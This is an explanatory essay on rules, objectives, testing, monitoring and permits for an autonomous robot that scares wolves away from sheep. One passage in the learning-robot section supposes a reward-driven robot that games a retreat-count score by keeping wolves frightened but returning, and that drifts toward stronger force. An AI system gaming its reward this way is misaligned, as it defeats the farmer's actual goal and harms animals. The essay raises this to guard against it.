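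The four-legged robot carries a thermal camera, an ordinary camera with an infrared lamp, a laser rangefinder, a white lamp and a loudspeaker. It has no ultrasound device, because the shepherd could not hear if it malfunctioned. It also carries nothing that can touch an animal. The shepherd sleeps in a hut nearby with a phone. The flock has no guard dogs.

### The rules

The robot may act only when all six of these conditions hold:

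1. It is between dusk and dawn, and the permit is in force for this pasture and this version of the software.
2. An animal is within 100 metres of the nearest sheep and has come at least 10 metres closer in the past 20 seconds.
3. The image classifier is at least 95% confident that the animal is a wolf in eight of ten consecutive frames, and the rangefinder puts its shoulder height between 60 and 90 centimetres.
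4. The thermal camera shows no person, and no warm object that the robot has failed to identify, within 150 metres of the robot or 50 metres of the wolf's way out.
5. No smaller animal is within 30 metres of the wolf, and no dog is in view.
6. The wolf has an open way out, at least 90 degrees wide and 300 metres deep, with no road, cliff, fence or livestock in it.

It then follows an escalation sequence, moving to the next step only if the wolf is still approaching when the time runs out.

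| Step | What the robot may do | Cap | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shine a steady light on the ground in front of the wolf | 10 seconds | Nobody |
| 2 | Flash the light and play a recorded voice | 20 seconds, 85 decibels | Nobody |
| 3 | Play bursts of louder noise | Three bursts of 2 seconds, 100 decibels | The shepherd, unless the wolf is attacking a sheep |
| 4 | Walk towards the wolf | 20 metres, and no nearer to the wolf than 30 metres | The shepherd, always |

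The decibel caps apply at the nearest animal or person, including sheep. Each wolf may have at most two encounters with the robot a night, at least half an hour apart, with at most 60 seconds of light and noise in total. If a wolf attacks, the robot may go straight to step 3, even after the second encounter, but the 60-second limit still applies. The robot can't tell one wolf from another, so it counts them all as the same wolf.

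The robot stops at once if the wolf turns away or stands still without touching a sheep. It also stops if a person, a dog or a young animal appears, if the wolf's way out closes, if a sensor fails, or if its battery falls below 30%. After a fault, the shepherd must check the robot before it restarts. Nobody can raise a cap from the phone.

Whenever a condition fails or a check gives no clear answer, the robot stands still with its lamp and speaker off and alerts the shepherd. If it needs permission and the shepherd does not reply within a minute, it treats permission as refused.

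The log records every animal that comes within range, including those the robot leaves alone, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them. It stores pictures from 30 seconds before each encounter to five minutes after, the classifier's scores, which conditions held, the sound level, the distance, the shepherd's replies and the software version.

### Three encounters

At 2:10 a.m., a lone adult wolf comes out of the trees towards the flock. It is 60 metres from the robot, and the nearest sheep is 20 metres behind the robot. All six conditions hold, so the robot turns on its light. The wolf stops, then keeps coming, and the robot moves to step 2. The sound is capped at 85 decibels at the nearest sheep, so it is only about 75 decibels at the wolf, which is three times as far from the speaker. The wolf still turns away after eight seconds, and the robot switches everything off.

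The wolf returns at half past three and leaves only after the full 30 seconds of steps 1 and 2. When it comes back at twenty to five, the two allowed encounters have been used up, so the robot only alerts the shepherd. If the wolf attacks before the shepherd arrives, the robot can still use the three loud bursts, which fit within its remaining 12 seconds. Under this rule, some sheep will die that a third scare might have saved. But a wolf that has come back twice is probably habituating already, and a third scare would speed that up.

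The second visitor is a wolf with two pups half her height. Condition 5 fails, so the robot never turns on the light. The shepherd can walk out and drive the family off. This will frighten the pups too, but a person can see where they are running and hold back. If the pups are still in the trees, the robot will detect only their mother and start its deterrent, then stop when the first pup appears. The rule works worst in autumn, when pups are so close to adult size that the robot will treat them as adults and only the caps will protect them.

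The third is a walker's husky, running ahead at first light. The classifier labels it a wolf with 97% confidence, and its height is consistent with a wolf's. Errors like this are common enough to plan for. In *Intelligent bear deterrence system based on computer vision*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2025) describe a solar-powered device in Qinghai, China, that squirts pepper spray at bears without human approval. On its validation pictures, the detector misclassified 6.4% of Tibetan mastiffs and 1.76% of people as bears.

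Condition 4 fails because the husky's owner is 120 metres behind it, so the dog is safe. If a ridge hid the owner, the machine would shine a light on the grass for ten seconds and perhaps play a recorded voice. Those steps come first to cover cases like this.

Two checks give less protection than they seem to if the same weather makes both fail. Suppose the dog check and the person check each fail 6% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both checks fail in 0.36% of cases. But if fog occurs one night in ten, and each check fails 60% of the time in fog and never otherwise, both fail in 3.6% of cases. The robot should therefore switch itself off in fog.

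If the classifier correctly recognises the husky and the husky starts killing sheep, the robot stays silent. A rule-maker could allow step 2 against an attacking dog, but would then have to test the robot on dogs as well.

### An objective with constraints

An engineer can write the same rules as an objective, which the robot tries to do well on, and constraints, which it may not break:

minimise E[A] + k × E[T]

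subject to L₂ ≤ 85, L₃ ≤ 100, T ≤ 60, N ≤ 2 and U = 0

E means the expected value. A is the number of sheep that wolves attack in a night, and T is the seconds of light and noise each wolf receives. L₂ and L₃ are the sound levels in decibels at the nearest animal or person in steps 2 and 3. N is the number of encounters per wolf, excluding responses to an attack, and U is the number of times the robot acts when a condition is not met. The weight k is small, say 0.001, so 30 seconds of stimulus counts as much as 0.03 of an attacked sheep. Without this weight, nothing would favour using less force than the caps allow, and the robot could operate right at its limits, as the filming drone did when it stayed close to its 20-metre boundary.

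The sheep robot always has a lawful option because its rules limit what it does, and doing nothing satisfies all of them. If a wolf approaches, the robot can still obey "never walk to within 30 metres of a wolf", but it would break a rule that said "always be at least 30 metres from a wolf". In the tiger simulation by Pueyo and colleagues, by contrast, the drone started inside the animal's field of view, where it was already breaking a rule, and the controller could find no permitted plan. A separate routine had to steer the drone out, which took 8 to 10.5 seconds and came with no guarantee.

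Limits on averages can also fail to protect individual animals. The usual mathematical framework for this kind of problem, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps costs separate from reward and limits each cost, but the limit normally applies to the expected total. A robot limited to an average of two encounters per wolf could leave nine wolves alone and scare the tenth 20 times. The caps here apply to every wolf on every night, and a simple counter outside the learning software should enforce them.

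### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

A designer could drop the constraints and subtract a penalty for harm instead. Suppose the penalty is €50 for each point of harm, on the scale from the fox example, where an hour of severe suffering counts as 10 points. The robot will then accept any harm up to

h = V × Δp / λ

where V is the value of the sheep at risk, Δp is how much the extra force lowers the chance of losing them, and λ is the price of a point of harm. If the extra force lowers that chance by only 2 percentage points, the results are as follows.

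| Value at risk | Harm the penalty allows | Equivalent in severe suffering |
|---|---|---|
| €200 (one sheep) | 0.08 points | 29 seconds |
| €5,000 | 2 points | 12 minutes |
| €50,000 | 20 points | 2 hours |
| €500,000 | 200 points | 20 hours |

The wolf's pain is the same in every row, and only the value of the flock changes. No fixed penalty for harm is high enough to outweigh the value of every possible flock. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point with a robot that still chooses a collision with a penalty of 100 because it expects more reward elsewhere.

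One way to stop the robot from breaking a rule is to set the penalty higher than anything it could gain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large enough penalty makes the best strategy a safe one. But the size needed depends on the rewards. If the lowest reward is zero, doubling the highest reward doubles the minimum penalty, so a farmer who buys more valuable sheep would need to reset it. The proof covers only the best strategy, which a learning system may never find. *CSPO* (2026) also notes that very large penalties can make training unstable and the learner overly cautious.

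Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use an example that translates easily to wolves. Let x run from 0 to 90 degrees, with the damage to the flock equal to cos x and the force on the wolf equal to sin x. Gentle force barely reduces the damage, while strong force reduces it a lot. If the rules cap force at 0.5, the best permitted choice is 30 degrees. A robot with a penalty minimises damage + c × force instead:

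| Choice | Damage | Force | Total if c = 0.9 | Total if c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (no force) | 1 | 0 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| 30° (at the cap) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 90° (full force) | 0 | 1 | **0.90** | 1.10 |

The robot uses full force, twice the cap, with the lower penalty and never acts with the higher one. Full force and inaction tie at exactly c = 1, and no value of c makes the robot choose 30 degrees.

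The same difficulty can appear in practice. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training, raising it whenever the model violates the 70% minimum, hit the target with 15 of 20 settings. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt requires another training run.

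For a regulator, the best argument for constraints is that other people can check them. Anyone with a sound meter can test whether a robot exceeds 100 decibels. If the maker raises the limit to 110, the change is obvious, whereas lowering a penalty from 50 to 40 looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. The sheep robot uses both, with k as the penalty.

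They also recommend building limits in directly where possible. If the amplifier cannot produce more than 100 decibels at the nearest animal, the robot needs no training to stay under the cap. The robot can enforce its timers and counters in the same way, but the rules about people, pups and dogs depend on recognition, so they need most of the testing.

### What a learning robot would learn

The robot above does not learn in the field. Suppose it did, and earned one point each time a wolf retreated. Suppose also that the light, the voice and the loud noise each drive off 80% of wolves at first, but wolves get used to the milder ones sooner. Each use reduces the effect of the light by 10%, the voice by 5% and the noise by 2%.

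| Uses of each | Light | Voice | Loud noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 28% | 48% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 29% | 53% |

After ten uses of each, the robot gets more than twice as much reward from the noise as from the light, so it uses the noise more and more, although nobody programmed it to prefer force. If it also had an ultrasonic horn or rubber bullets, it would probably move on to those when the noise lost its effect.

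*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) explains that habituation wears off once the stimulus stops, so resting the light might restore its effect. The robot may never detect this, because it gets no new results from a light it has stopped using. The bird-scarer that learns sequences of sounds at least varies what it plays.

Counting retreats also gives the robot a higher score when it fails to keep wolves away. If each retreat earns one point, a wolf that comes back and retreats ten times earns the robot ten points, while one that stays away all summer after a single scare earns it only one. The robot would score highest if wolves were frightened enough to retreat each time but not enough to stay away.

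Counting sheep alive at dawn is closer to what the farmer wants. But if wolves attack once in 50 nights, the robot gets almost no feedback in a season. Without condition 2, it might also learn to patrol the forest and frighten wolves that had no interest in sheep. Engineers can instead train the software between seasons, using the logs, with the caps fixed and the number of wolf-free nights as the score. They then need to test the new software.

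### Four stages of testing

The first stage uses recorded images, so mistakes don't frighten any animals. The German mAInZaun project aims to build a system that detects wolves near livestock fences and starts deterrents automatically. Because wild wolves are rarely photographed, Dede and Förster (2025), in *ShadowWolf*, set up cameras at wolf enclosures in two wildlife parks. They collected 90,750 pictures, 12% of them at night, over three days in March and about three weeks in January and February.

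They labelled 1,140 of the pictures by hand as a reference set, none of them taken between 9:30 pm and 6:30 am. A detector could do very well on that set and still fail at 2 am in July, when wolves have thin summer coats. Testers should therefore report results separately for each season, light level and site. They should also keep whole sites out of the training data. The park cameras took two pictures a second, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

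Dede and Förster want the system to keep retraining on site, with help from ordinary people who vote on whether a picture shows a wolf. This could fix the problem with summer coats. But these voters may well mistake a husky for a wolf, so a retrained model should go back to the first stage.

In the second stage, the robot works on the pasture with its lamp and speaker disconnected and logs what it would have done. Rickards and colleagues tested the Felixer in a similar way in Tasmania. They used both wild and captive animals, which quickly gave them many passes and a good range of ages and sizes. They also recommended surveying the local species before any live use and repeating the tests after the planned AI upgrade.

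Their analysis kept the 4,376 of 6,650 activations that identifiable animals had caused. The rest came from people, vehicles, moving plants and things nobody could identify. Leaving these out makes sense for comparing species, but the unidentified ones matter for safety because one could be a child in a raincoat. Anyone testing a sheep robot should count every would-be firing at an unidentified object as an error until someone shows otherwise.

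The third stage is a limited trial on one pasture, with only steps 1 and 2 switched on and somebody watching who can stop the robot. This stage is needed because tests with the speaker disconnected can't show whether wolves run away or whether they hurt themselves while fleeing. The operator should alternate weeks with and without the deterrents and set the conditions for passing before the trial starts.

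Chen and colleagues' trial of the bear device shows that a field deployment without errors can prove little. They staged 100 tests with people, dogs, livestock and other targets, and report that the spray triggered with 97.2% accuracy. That figure combines missed bears with sprayed bystanders, which a regulator should look at separately. Three units also ran on their own for 30 days, overlapping with the tests. Bears set off the spray three times, all at the same unit, and retreated each time. There were no false activations, but the monitoring camera also recorded no people, so the deployment adds no evidence beyond the staged tests about how often the device would spray a person.

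The fourth stage is monitoring, which lasts as long as the robot is in use.

### How much a clean record proves

If a machine makes an error on a share p of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance that it makes none in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

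p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without yet having a disastrous complication.

The Felixer did not fire in any of 273 passes by people in the desert. The trial shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1.1% (3 divided by 273). If the true rate were that high, a trial of this size would still record no firings one time in 20. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 passes without a firing.

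The University of York uses a stricter version that puts the chance at 2.5% instead of 5%. This changes the 3 to about 3.7, which raises the limit for the Felixer to about 1.3% and the number of clean passes needed to about 37,000. A single error has a larger effect than switching to the stricter version. In the original version, it changes the 3 to 4.7, so the tester needs about 47,000 passes to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

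If 20 walkers cross the pasture each night, one robot would take more than four years to log 30,000 passes. A hundred robots could log them in 15 nights at that rate, but the test would cover only the weather on those nights. Thirty volunteers who each walk past a thousand times don't provide 30,000 independent passes, because a robot that misjudges one volunteer's hat may misjudge it every time.

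It is more practical to require more evidence for actions that could do more harm. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable if the worst result is a light on the grass, and 300 passes without an error are enough to support that rate. The voice might need 3,000. Louder noise could require 30,000, or remain under the shepherd's control. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot that makes 2,400 passes a season would make such an error about once in four seasons, and 100 robots would make about 24 every season.

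### What to watch after release

| What to monitor | Warning sign | What it may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat exposures | The robot scares wolves on several nights running | Habituation, a den nearby, or a carcass that attracts them | Stop, then search for the den or carcass |
| Injuries | A limping wolf, a dead animal nearby, or sheep hurt in a panic | An unsafe way out, or force that is too strong | Suspend the robot and call a vet |
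| Return rate | Wolves come back after two nights instead of ten | The deterrent is wearing off | Change the method or pen the sheep at night |
| Steps used | More encounters reach step 3 | Habituation, or a change in the software | Return to the last approved version and investigate |
| Faults | More restarts, blank pictures or failed checks | Dirt, damage or a weak battery | Repair, then test with the speaker off |
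| Wrong targets | Any action on a person, or a cluster of dogs or deer | The classifier does not suit the site | For a person, stop every robot with that software |

If the robot logs no wolves, they may have left for good, somebody may have shot them, or mud may have covered the lens. The shepherd could check that the robot still responds by wheeling a heated model of a wolf past it once a week, with the speaker disconnected. The shepherd should also ask the neighbours whether they have lost animals, in case the wolves have only moved to their land.

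The robot's cameras lose sight of a wolf within a few hundred metres, so somebody should search the escape route for injured animals after a sample of encounters. Collars on a few wolves would show much more, including how far they run, though fitting a collar also stresses the wolf.

Some errors happen by chance, so the permit should state in advance how many are too many. Suppose it allows 1% of the robot's actions to be directed at the wrong animals. In 100 actions, we would expect about one error. Four or more would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 1%, so the fourth error is a reasonable point to suspend the robot. A single action against a person should be enough to suspend it.

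### Who reads the logs, and when permission lapses

The maker and the farmer both need the logs, but neither should be the only one to check them, because the maker wants to sell robots and the farmer may overlook faults in a machine that saves sheep. The wildlife agency could appoint an auditor and charge the maker a fee, so that the maker does not choose who examines its product. The robot should number its records and send a copy of each to the agency at once, so that a missing number reveals a deleted record.

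An auditor who cannot watch every video can check a random sample and apply the rule of three again. If 300 records contain no wrong targets, wrong targets probably make up less than 1% of the whole log. The sample must include encounters in which the robot did nothing, because the wolves it missed are among them. The auditor should also judge the pictures before seeing the robot's classification, which could sway the verdict.

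Pictures raise a privacy problem, because some will show walkers. Chen and colleagues' device stores no images, only a record that it detected a bear. This protects privacy, but nobody can check later whether the animal was actually a bear or, for example, a mastiff. A compromise is to blur faces automatically and delete pictures after 90 days unless they show an error or an injury.

Permission should last one grazing season. It should lapse earlier if the robot moves to another pasture, if anyone changes the software or retrains the classifier, or if the agency has received no logs for two weeks. Any action on a person, or any serious injury to an animal, should suspend it immediately. Permission should also end if sheep losses have not fallen after an agreed trial. One season on one pasture may be too short to tell whether they have, so the agency should pool results from several farms.

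The permit can be a digital key that expires, so the robot goes back to doing nothing unless the agency renews it. An expired key could leave 200 sheep unguarded on a mountain with a few hours' notice, so the robot should warn the farmer two weeks before a scheduled expiry. The permit should also require the farmer to keep a night pen or a shepherd ready in case of a sudden suspension.
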